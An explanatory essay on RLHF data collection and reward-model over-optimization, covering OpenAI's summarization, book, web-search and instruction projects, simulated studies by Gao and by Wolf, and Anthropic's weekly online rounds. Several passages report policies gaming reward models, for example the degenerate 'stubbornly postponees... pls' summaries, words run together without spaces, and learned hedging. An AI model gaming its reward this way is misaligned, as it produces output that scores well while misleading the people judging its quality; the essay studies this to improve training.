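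Comparing the 2020 project with the 2019 one doesn't isolate the effect of batches either, because model size, the supervision of labelers and PPO's value function also changed. The value function estimates, partway through a summary, how much reward the summary will eventually earn. It shared a network with the policy in 2019, but in 2020 the researchers gave it a separate network and found in a direct comparison that this clearly increased reward.

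The batches also differed in difficulty. When Huang and colleagues refitted reward models to the released training labels, their largest model's accuracy ranged from 63% on one validation batch to 77% on another. A reward model could therefore appear to improve between rounds only because the later validation pairs were easier.

The same reproduction provides some indirect evidence on whether a policy needs labels on its own outputs. Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and collected no new human comparisons. They trained their reward models only on judgments of OpenAI's summaries, then used them to score Pythia's. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model used as the judge instead of people, preferred summaries from their best 6.9B policy to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. On this task, old labels on summaries from a varied set of policies were apparently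 enough to train a good policy from a different model family.

They were not always enough. In two runs with 1B models, the policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from their starting points and earned high rewards, partly by running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

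## How far could OpenAI's reward models be optimized, and how much should extra rounds help?

Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2020. They used PPO to train a series of policies against rm3, the 1.3B reward model from the third round of labels. They varied the KL coefficient, so some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved very far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

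With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more, as the reward model's scores predicted. With heavier optimization, the average score kept rising, but labelers' preference for the summaries fell below the predicted level and then declined. With the heaviest optimization, policies with higher scores wrote summaries that labelers liked less.

Stiennon and colleagues printed samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point, about 14 times as far as their final 1.3B policy. Its summary of a post by a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a plea for help. Summaries of other posts follow the same template. Somebody "stubbornly postponees" a gymnastics hobby or a job search, this is "negatively effecting" something, and the writer wants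 it changed "pls". As the researchers noted, the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The policy seems to have learned phrases that rm3 scored highly whatever the post was about.

A test of the final reward models suggests where the begging came from. The researchers took human-written summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time, while the 6.7B model did so only about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where people often want advice, so the smaller model may have learned to favor summaries that end with a question. If rm3 had the same bias, PPO would have exaggerated it.

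OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a policy about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The final summarization policies had moved 18 and 14 nats. Their reward models had 37% more labels than rm3, which may have raised that limit, but the published PPO curve covers only rm3, so it is unclear whether the final policies stopped before or after their own peak.

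### Best-of-N sampling against ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling, drawing up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3B supervised model. The KL divergence of this procedure has an exact formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At $N = 2{,}048$, the KL divergence is 6.6 nats. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000. Best-of-N sampling therefore tests the reward model only under mild optimization, and can't practically reach the KL divergence at which PPO produced the landlord summary.

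The researchers applied it to the two final reward models, rm3 and ROUGE, the automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary. Labelers' preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, for summaries chosen by ROUGE score than for summaries chosen by any of the reward models' scores.

ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models. On pairs from the 6.7B PPO policy, it agreed with them only about 50% of the time, compared with 62% for the 6.7B reward model. A learned reward model can be over-optimized, but on this evidence it remained informative under more optimization than ROUGE did.

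When best-of-N and PPO summaries had the same average score, labelers judged them about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model. A KL divergence of 6 nats therefore corresponds to different average scores for the two methods.

### The bias towards length

The researchers looked for specific errors in the reward models by asking labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other people then compared the edited version with the original without knowing which was which. The 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and the human judges preferred it 84.1%.

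When an edit made a summary shorter, however, humans preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%. In the same table, when an edit made the summary longer, humans preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. So the reward model usually scored improved summaries higher, but it did so too rarely when the improvement made them shorter.

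A bias of this size hardly matters when the reward model only ranks two ordinary summaries, but it matters more once a policy can choose how much to write. In this project, the 48-token limit kept the effect small. OpenAI's later models for following instructions could write longer outputs, and in some experiments the optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

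More labels of the same kind would have corrected such errors slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, the fourth round's 17,564 labels would have added half a point if they had resembled the earlier ones. A new round helps more than that only if labels on the new policies' outputs correct errors that those policies exploit.

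### Replacing the labelers with a model

Nobody at OpenAI had measured that benefit, partly because each point on an over-optimization curve takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human labelers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

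"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its labels. It optimized policies against a proxy, with PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored the outputs with both models. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy and $N = 10$, best-of-N sampling picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. With $N = 100$, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34.

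Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell in a regular way. The curves are simplest in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-N sampling the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises with distance and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains fade. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula also has some support from outside this setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula's error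 was half that of a quadratic curve when GPT-4 judged quality.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only if they were new. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimize more than a small one.

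The experiments also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but didn't improve its gold score at any given distance, so it worked like ending the training run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak gold score, but raising that peak requires a better reward model.

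### What k rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons. Suppose a policy is to travel a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model, so that every round starts again at the steep beginning of the curve. One round covers a distance of $d/k$ and earns $R(d/k)$. Adding up $k$ such rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

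because $\log(d/k) = \log d - \log k$. The rounds therefore add $\beta d \log k$ to what a single round would have earned.

Take the invented values $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, which is a KL divergence of 100 nats.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gold reward per round | Total gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.59 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.81 | 7.25 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 9.33 |

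The comparison is fair to the single round because its length of 10 is close to optimal. Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, or $d = 10.3$ with these values. Four rounds give more than twice the reward of the single round.

Doubling the number of rounds always adds 2.08, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The second round adds 2.08, the third 1.22 and the fourth 0.86. A laboratory that pays for labelers and a new training run each round would eventually stop, even if the formula were exactly right.

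Extra rounds do not change $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues connect this to two varieties of Goodhart's law. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, picking high scores partly means picking favorable noise, so the true quality rises more slowly than the score. They call this regressional Goodhart and associate it with $\alpha$. They call errors that come from distribution shift extremal Goodhart and associate them mainly with $\beta$. This is the part that fresh comparisons can repair.

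### Do the assumptions hold?

The formula can't hold for every number of rounds. In the example, it predicts a gold reward of 16.9 with 100 rounds, and the prediction grows without limit as rounds are added. This happens because $\log d$ falls without limit as $d$ approaches zero, which makes very short rounds appear unrealistically productive. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which stays finite near zero but predicted their data at large distances much less well. With the same invented coefficients, that version still favors four rounds over one, with rewards of 6.2 and 2.8, but its prediction never exceeds 10 for any number of rounds.

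The derivation also assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. They could well improve, since a reward model that keeps its old labels has more data each time, but they could also get worse, because labels on pairs from the same trained policy are noisier. If $\alpha$ drops from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over the four rounds, the gains per round are 1.81, 1.31, 0.81 and 0.31. The total of 4.25 is still better than the gain from one round, but a fifth round would add almost nothing.

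Gao and colleagues also assumed that distances add up, so that four rounds of 2.5 take the policy to 10. They based this on how KL grew within a single run, roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so that its square root, the distance, grew steadily. But a new reward model may push the policy in a new direction or reverse part of the last round's movement. If the four steps were at right angles to each other, the policy would end at a distance of 5. That alone would not reduce the total gain of 7.25, because the formula depends only on the length of each step. The gain would shrink if a later round undid something useful that the policy had learned in an earlier one.

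A larger difficulty is that the formula assumes each round continues from the last round's policy. In OpenAI's summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues instead started each PPO policy from a supervised model, and Anthropic's team also went back to its starting model every round. A policy that starts over has to cover the whole distance in one run, against one reward model. Earlier rounds can then help only by making that reward model more robust, which in the formula means a smaller $\beta$. To reach 7.25 in a single run of length 10, $\beta$ would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.12. The k-round formula doesn't indicate whether three earlier rounds of labels would lower $\beta$ that much.

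### Four simulated rounds

Gao and colleagues left testing repeated rounds to future work. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 410 million, and their proxies 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a proxy and used PPO to optimize a policy against it. They ran nearly every version eight times with different random seeds.

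The experiments varied the proxy reward model's training data. One version used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, another pooled the comparisons from all rounds, and a third drew equally from every round for a total of 1,000. In every version, the policy restarted from the supervised model each round.

Repeated rounds helped a great deal, with most of the improvement coming in the first three. In round one, the gold score fell sharply once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. By round four, the gold score stayed positive at the same distances in every version, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Some over-optimization still remained in every version.

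In the version with only the newest comparisons, the fourth proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons, just like the first, yet its policy deteriorated much less at long distances. The main difference was that the labels now compared outputs of an optimized policy. This is close to the experiment missing from OpenAI's summarization project, although Wolf and colleagues had the resources to run this version only four times, fewer than the others.

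Pooling all the data did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round the pooled proxy had up to 4,000 comparisons, so its advantage may come mostly from having more data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and if a similar threshold applied to these smaller models, the unpooled versions had too few comparisons to reach it. With the total held at 1,000 comparisons, an equal mixture from all rounds did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so the old ones evidently kept some value, perhaps because a policy that starts over passes through the kinds of output they cover. This result supports the decision by OpenAI's and Anthropic's teams to keep their old data.

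A theoretical argument also suggests a need for labels on more than the starting policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of those outputs. However, the paper proposes using only the existing labels to correct the reward model as the policy changes, and in its experiments this led to a higher final reward than standard PPO. New labels may therefore not be the only way to keep a reward model accurate on the current policy's outputs.

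Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from the previous round's final policy, as in the k-round formula. Policies that had over-optimized in an early round did not recover, and the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

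This is weaker evidence against the formula than it first appears. In the example, each of the formula's four rounds covers 6.25 nats and stops well before the peak. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round, which took the first policy far past its peak, and then started the next round from that over-optimized policy. They recommend stopping early if the next policy will continue from the last one. Nobody in these studies tested many short rounds in sequence.

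Late rounds can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward model's data. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which also used simulated choices, earlier online algorithms improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. A slight change to the policy update rule prevented the collapse. So when gains level off or reverse after a few rounds, as they did for Wolf and colleagues, policy training may be part of the cause.

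### What simulated labelers leave out

A gold reward model scores outputs the same way throughout, whereas human labelers get tired and their standards can drift from month to month. Gao and colleagues always labeled the higher-scoring output as the better one, even when the two scores were almost equal. People are less consistent on close pairs, which are common in late rounds, so simulations probably overstate how useful those rounds would be with human labelers. Gao and colleagues also tried choosing some labels by chance, but the results were noisier and they went back to always choosing the higher-scoring output.

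The gold and proxy models also resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Both had the GPT-3 design in the 2022 experiments, and they may make some of the same errors. When a policy exploits an error that both models make, the gold score goes up and the experiment records an improvement. Anthropic's team faced a version of this problem when it split its comparisons in half and used a second reward model to check the first, a method Lambert describes in his lecture slides.

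The sponge riddle shows how a gold score can mislead. With $N = 30{,}000$, best-of-N sampling picked an answer about potholes, which let water into a road and damage passing cars. The gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". By the experiment's measure, the extra optimization had improved the answer, but most people would still prefer "A sponge".

Gao and colleagues thought the main thing missing from their work was the gap between labels and what people actually want. This gap appears when labelers choose an answer because it looks right, as they may have done in 2019 when they rewarded copied sentences. Labels in a simulation are correct by definition, so each new round brings the policy closer to the truth, but a new round with human labelers corrects the reward model only where they notice the mistake.

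## Did OpenAI's book, web-search and instruction projects keep collecting on current policies?

After the Reddit project, OpenAI's researchers applied the same procedure to three harder tasks: summarizing whole novels, answering questions with a web browser, and following customers' written instructions. For all three, they trained GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters, mostly with a KL coefficient of 0.02, less than half the 2020 value. The projects differed much more in how often the researchers asked labelers to judge outputs from newly trained policies.

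### Books: a policy that writes its own inputs

A novel was too long for GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at once, and labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read one. Wu and colleagues therefore split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. A labeler could judge any step in minutes by reading only the text the model had been given.

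The researchers first trained a supervised model on summaries written by labelers. They then ran "many iterations" of fitting a reward model and training a policy against it. Each time, labelers compared outputs from the current best policy, and the researchers trained on all the data collected so far.

The idea of a current policy is more complicated in the tree of summaries, because a model writes the inputs to every level above the lowest. To collect a comparison at a higher level, the researchers ran the best available model on the levels below, then sampled two summaries of the resulting text from the policy they wanted to train. Such a comparison can go out of date if the policy's summaries change or if the inputs from the level below change. At times the best model for passages was an RLHF policy while the best one for the next level up was still a supervised model.

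Extra rounds of training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. The researchers therefore began with the passages at the start of each book, added the first group summary once the passage summaries looked reasonable, and later sampled from the whole tree. They had no fixed rule for when to move to the next stage.

New comparisons of higher-level summaries could not correct every mistake made at lower levels, because labelers judged each summary only against its direct input. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, which the rest of the chapter shows is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and described a marriage proposal. A labeler working one level up would have read about a proposal and had no reason to object. The researchers also rewarded each step separately, so a policy gained nothing by writing passage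 summaries that would be useful at higher levels.

They dealt with another known problem, the preference for long summaries, by instructing labelers to rate how good each summary was for its length. Length then had an insignificant effect on the ratings.

Later training did not always help. Policies trained on the whole tree did about as well as those trained only on the opening part, and the final 175B whole-tree policy was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that comparisons at higher levels were noisier, because labelers agreed less when the input summaries were less coherent. But the last policy got lower ratings at every level, including the lowest, where the reward model had not become significantly less accurate. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug or chance variation between runs.

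The researchers also considered starting each PPO run from the previous RLHF policy, as the k-round formula assumes, but found that the policies lost variety. At one point their model strongly favored summaries beginning with a character's name and the word "reflects". After that they always started from the most recent supervised policy. They also tried updating the previous reward model on only the newest data, which saved computing time, but they could not tell whether the result was better or worse.

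The book project used a combined total of about 100,000 comparisons and demonstrations (outputs written by people for the model to imitate). Wu and colleagues do not say how many were comparisons, how many comparisons came from each policy or how many rounds there were.

The book project's most controlled experiment tested whether collecting comparisons was more useful than collecting more demonstrations, a test that OpenAI could not afford in 2020. For passages at the start of books, a 6B RLHF policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as a supervised model trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, the RLHF policy was significantly better than a supervised model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison also took labelers about a third as long as a demonstration. But all the comparisons in this experiment came from supervised policies,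 and each RLHF policy had only one round of training, so the experiment did not test whether collecting more comparisons from the RLHF policies would help.

### Web search: reusing comparisons from evaluations

Nakano and colleagues gave their model a text-based browser, which it used to search the web, follow links and quote passages. It then wrote an answer from its quotations. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers first trained a supervised model on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser, then had labelers compare pairs of answers along with their references.

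Each comparison took about 10 minutes, so the full set of 21,548 took around 3,600 hours. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

Nakano and colleagues do not describe any rounds of collection. They sampled answers from models of different sizes, mainly 175B, trained with different methods and settings. They had collected many of the comparisons to evaluate models, for example when choosing hyperparameters, and did not want to waste them, since each took 10 minutes. The mix of models in the data therefore depended on which ones the researchers had wanted to test.

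Most of the reward model's data came from supervised policies, with or without best-of-N sampling. Some may have come from policies trained with PPO, but the paper gives no breakdown. The description of the released dataset of 19,578 comparisons lists fields for the question, quotations, answers and preference scores, but none for the model that wrote each answer, so outsiders cannot easily work out the split.

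The researchers compared two uses of the reward model, picking the best of 64 answers and training a policy with PPO. Labelers preferred the 175B supervised model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO policy's answers to the supervised model's only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone, so the researchers left PPO out of their main evaluations.

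WebGPT gives several possible reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 sampling uses far more computation per question, needs no hyperparameter tuning, and lets the model try many more websites before the reward model picks an answer. The reward model may also have been easier to over-optimize with PPO than with best-of-N sampling, because it had trained mostly on answers from supervised and best-of-N policies.

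There is some evidence for this last explanation. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to predict what labelers would prefer. It predicted well when the answers had not been optimized with PPO. The 175B PPO policy had also moved about 12 nats from the supervised model, while the formula for best-of-N sampling gives only 3.2 nats for 64 answers. But the extra computation might explain the whole difference. To find out, the researchers could have added comparisons of the PPO policy's answers, retrained the reward model and run both methods again, but they do not report doing so.

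Best-of-N sampling also reduces the need for fresh comparisons. It only selects answers written by the supervised model, which never changes, so comparisons of that model's answers stay relevant. There can still be too few of them to cover the unusual answers that score highest among 64. By choosing best-of-N for their final system, Nakano and colleagues avoided much of the problem that online collection is meant to solve.

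### Instructions: many comparisons from each ranking

Ouyang and colleagues write in the InstructGPT paper that fitting a reward model and training a policy "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons collected on the current best policy. But they report that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies, and some from PPO policies.

The paper does not give the exact split or the number of rounds. However, PPO trains a policy against a reward model, so the team must have fitted at least one reward model before collecting the PPO outputs. The final reward model was therefore at least the second, and the researchers went back to labelers at least once with outputs from an RLHF policy.

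Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains a comparison for every possible pair:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The training set had 33,207 prompts, so it contained between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. That is many more than the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit project, but the pairs are not independent, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could carry.

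Because the same output could appear in as many as eight pairs, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. The reward model then scored each output only once, and it predicted held-out preferences much better.

The prompts were more up to date than most of the outputs. Customers rarely gave instructions to ordinary GPT-3, so labelers had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT model, a supervised model that OpenAI released as a test version in early 2021. OpenAI then collected prompts from customers who tried its early InstructGPT models, and these customer prompts made up 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. Hired labelers, rather than customers, ranked the outputs.

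Although most of the comparisons came from supervised policies, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175B supervised model 73% of the time. A separate group of labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. In another test, reward models predicted labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy when they had trained on those labelers' data and 69.6% when they had not.

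Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labelers' instructions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging. Collecting more comparisons on PPO outputs under the same instructions might have made the hedging worse. As future work, the researchers suggested having people search for prompts that expose such failures.

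### How closely did the projects follow the loop?

| Project | Amount of data | Source of the compared outputs | Did RLHF outputs go back into the reward model's data? | Rounds documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Wu and colleagues | About 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons combined | Current best policy; split not reported | Yes, according to the described procedure | "Many", with no number given |
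| Web search, Nakano and colleagues | 21,548 comparisons, about 16,000 for training | Mostly supervised and best-of-N policies; exact split not reported | Possibly some | None |
| Instructions, Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts, each giving up to 36 comparisons | Mostly supervised policies, some PPO; exact split not reported | Yes, for a minority of the data | No number given; at least two reward models implied |

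The book project came closest to the loop OpenAI described, and the web-search project was furthest from it. The instruction project completed the loop at least once but relied mainly on outputs from supervised policies. Even the book project did not collect data continuously, and Wu and colleagues left open whether training the reward model online, as in 2019, would have given better results.

All three projects trained their final PPO policies from supervised models, and none of the papers reports a test of how much comparisons of RLHF outputs helped. OpenAI's researchers could have used the continuous loop in this period, but they usually didn't work that way.

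## How did Anthropic's weekly rounds work?

In the last phase of their 2022 project, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers new RLHF policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, going back to labelers much more often than OpenAI had. They wanted an assistant that could help with any text-based task, and they chose conversation as the format because it is familiar to everyone and can accommodate almost any such task.

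### One round

A round began with the best policy the researchers could train at that point. They connected it to a chat interface, where a crowdworker asked for help, such as with getting a new dog and an old cat to live together. The interface showed two replies, which could come from the same model or two different ones. The worker chose the better reply, wrote a follow-up to it, and chose between two more replies. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

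Workers recorded each choice on a scale that Lambert describes as having eight points, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. An even number of points has no midpoint, so workers could not record a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons where the worker chose the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

Each turn became a separate training example, with the whole conversation up to that point as the prompt. A new policy therefore changed the prompts in the data as well as the replies, because its earlier replies were part of the conversation. In OpenAI's book project, too, a policy's outputs had become part of later inputs.

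The researchers then mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones and trained new reward models with 13 million to 52 billion (52B) parameters. Each reward model began as an ordinary language model, which they trained first on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on the crowdworkers' choices in a single pass. Finally, they used PPO to train new policies against the new reward models and put those policies in the interface for the next round.

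Bai and colleagues wrote that they retrained the models "from scratch" each time, meaning that they kept the original language training but didn't continue from the previous round's reward model or policy. They proposed continuing the loop indefinitely, but the paper covers only those five weeks or so.

Weekly batches were also common in later commercial practice. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early batches serve partly to calibrate the process, and the buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week.

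### Prompts and penalties

PPO needs many prompts but no labels, since the reward model scores the replies. The researchers took 137,000 prompts from the static dataset, Anthropic's comparisons from before the weekly rounds, by removing the two replies from each comparison. They generated another 369,000, or 73% of the total, by showing a large language model about ten good questions from people and having it write similar ones. Policies learned about equally fast from either source, so the researchers combined the two sets.

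A prompt could be a long conversation, but the policy wrote only one reply of at most 128 tokens. Other models had written the assistant's earlier turns. Training a policy over a whole conversation would have required another model to play the human, which the researchers left to future work.

The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, a twentieth of the value OpenAI mostly used in its later projects. The researchers also used no entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping outputs varied. The reward therefore did little to discourage a policy from moving far from its starting model or repeating itself.

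### The models that workers talked to

At the start of the project, the only model in the interface was a 52B model trained by context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had described this method. A plain language model behaves more like an assistant if its prompt begins with sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. Context distillation trains a model to behave that way without the sample conversations.

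The researchers placed the sample conversations in front of many other texts, half from the original training data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran a plain 52B model on each text and recorded its 50 most likely next tokens at every position, with their probabilities. Then they removed the sample conversations and trained a model to give the same probabilities, using the KL divergence between the recorded and new predictions as the loss. The 52B model in the interface had been trained this way to imitate how it behaved when given the sample conversations.

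This model was also the starting point for the RLHF policies. OpenAI's book, web-search and instruction projects had all started from models trained on demonstrations written by people. Anthropic's policies had no such stage, so apart from the sample conversations, nearly everything people taught them about being a good assistant came through comparisons.

Once the researchers had enough comparisons to fit a reward model, they added best-of-N sampling. For each reply, the context-distilled model usually wrote 16 candidates, and the interface showed the one the reward model scored highest. By the formula for best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence between these outputs and the original model's is only 1.8 nats. Best-of-N sampling was slower because workers had to wait for complete replies instead of watching them appear word by word. After workers reported the delay, the researchers raised the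 pay for these tasks.

The researchers deployed RLHF policies last. These differed mainly in how much data their reward models had trained on, but some were also trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

The harmlessness data came from red teaming, in which workers tried to get harmful responses from the model and chose the more harmful of two replies. Having them choose the more harmful reply later made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

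| Dataset | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N | Context-distilled model with the best of N replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The base and best-of-N data make up the static dataset. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on it while the online collection continued.

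The weekly rounds supplied only 14% of all Anthropic's comparisons and 19% of those about helpfulness. In OpenAI's Reddit project, 23% of the training pairs included a summary from a PPO policy, so Anthropic had a smaller share of comparisons on RLHF outputs even though its team went back to labelers more often. If best-of-N outputs also count, about 47% of Anthropic's comparisons involved outputs shaped by an earlier reward model, against 37% of OpenAI's.

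Each weekly round was also small. Spread evenly over five weeks, the online data comes to about 4,400 comparisons a week, a quarter of the last batch in the Reddit project, from some 1,100 conversations. The first week's comparisons would have made up 3% of the data for the next reward model. If that model was noticeably better, a few thousand comparisons on current outputs must have corrected errors that the other 140,000 had not.

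The online rounds added no red-teaming comparisons. They updated the reward models with comparisons of newer policies' answers to ordinary requests, but all the comparisons for harmful requests came from before the rounds began.

### Why several policies ran at once

RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied. This is a problem when the policy also writes the replies that workers compare, because a choice between two nearly identical replies provides little information. Bai and colleagues therefore deployed several snapshots together, some from different points in the same training run and others from different weeks. They described this as a partial solution that "perhaps" made the data more diverse. They did not report comparing the data's diversity with and without the extra snapshots.

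Running several snapshots also let the researchers track progress. When the two replies in a conversation came from different models, each choice counted as a win for one of them. From the win counts $N_A$ and $N_B$, the researchers estimated ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$ by maximizing

$$N_A \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + N_B \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, but each model gets one rating instead of each reply getting its own score. If this week's policy wins 60 of 100 choices against last week's, the best-fitting gap between their ratings is $\log(60/40) = 0.41$, or about 70 Elo points. With more than two models, the researchers fitted all the ratings together, so they could rank two models even if no worker had compared them directly.

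The researchers also added these comparisons to the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had done the same in 2019 with the queries they used to track progress, but those queries compared the current policy with the original GPT-2. Anthropic's team could compare recent policies with each other, which gave the reward model examples of the small differences between them.

### Choosing labelers by their writing

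Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of replies. They began with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) who held its "Masters" qualification. About 20 of these workers had produced about 80% of the data, so the researchers read a sample of their conversations and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. The researchers did not select workers for agreeing with them about which reply was better.

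Anthropic's researchers also hired people through the freelance site Upwork. The group of "select" workers had around 30 members, about half from each site. MTurk pays by the task, which gives workers a reason to work fast, while Upwork workers can be paid by the hour. The MTurk half took on more work, had quicker conversations and usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a week. The researchers thought hourly pay, which OpenAI had used for its summarization labelers, made very high-quality conversations easier to get, but most of their data came from workers paid by the task.

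A larger pool of MTurk workers received tasks less regularly, mainly for red teaming. In an anonymous survey, 82% of the 115 respondents from this pool and 68% of the 28 select respondents described themselves as white, and most respondents in both groups had a college degree. The reward models learned to predict the choices of these workers, who were not representative of the people who might use an assistant.

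### What the instructions asked for

Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not to define good behavior, so they mostly let workers judge for themselves what was "helpful" or "harmful". They still gave fairly specific written guidance on helpfulness, asking for the kind of help a friend or an expert on the subject might give and warning against vague chatter, invented facts and claims to have a human life.

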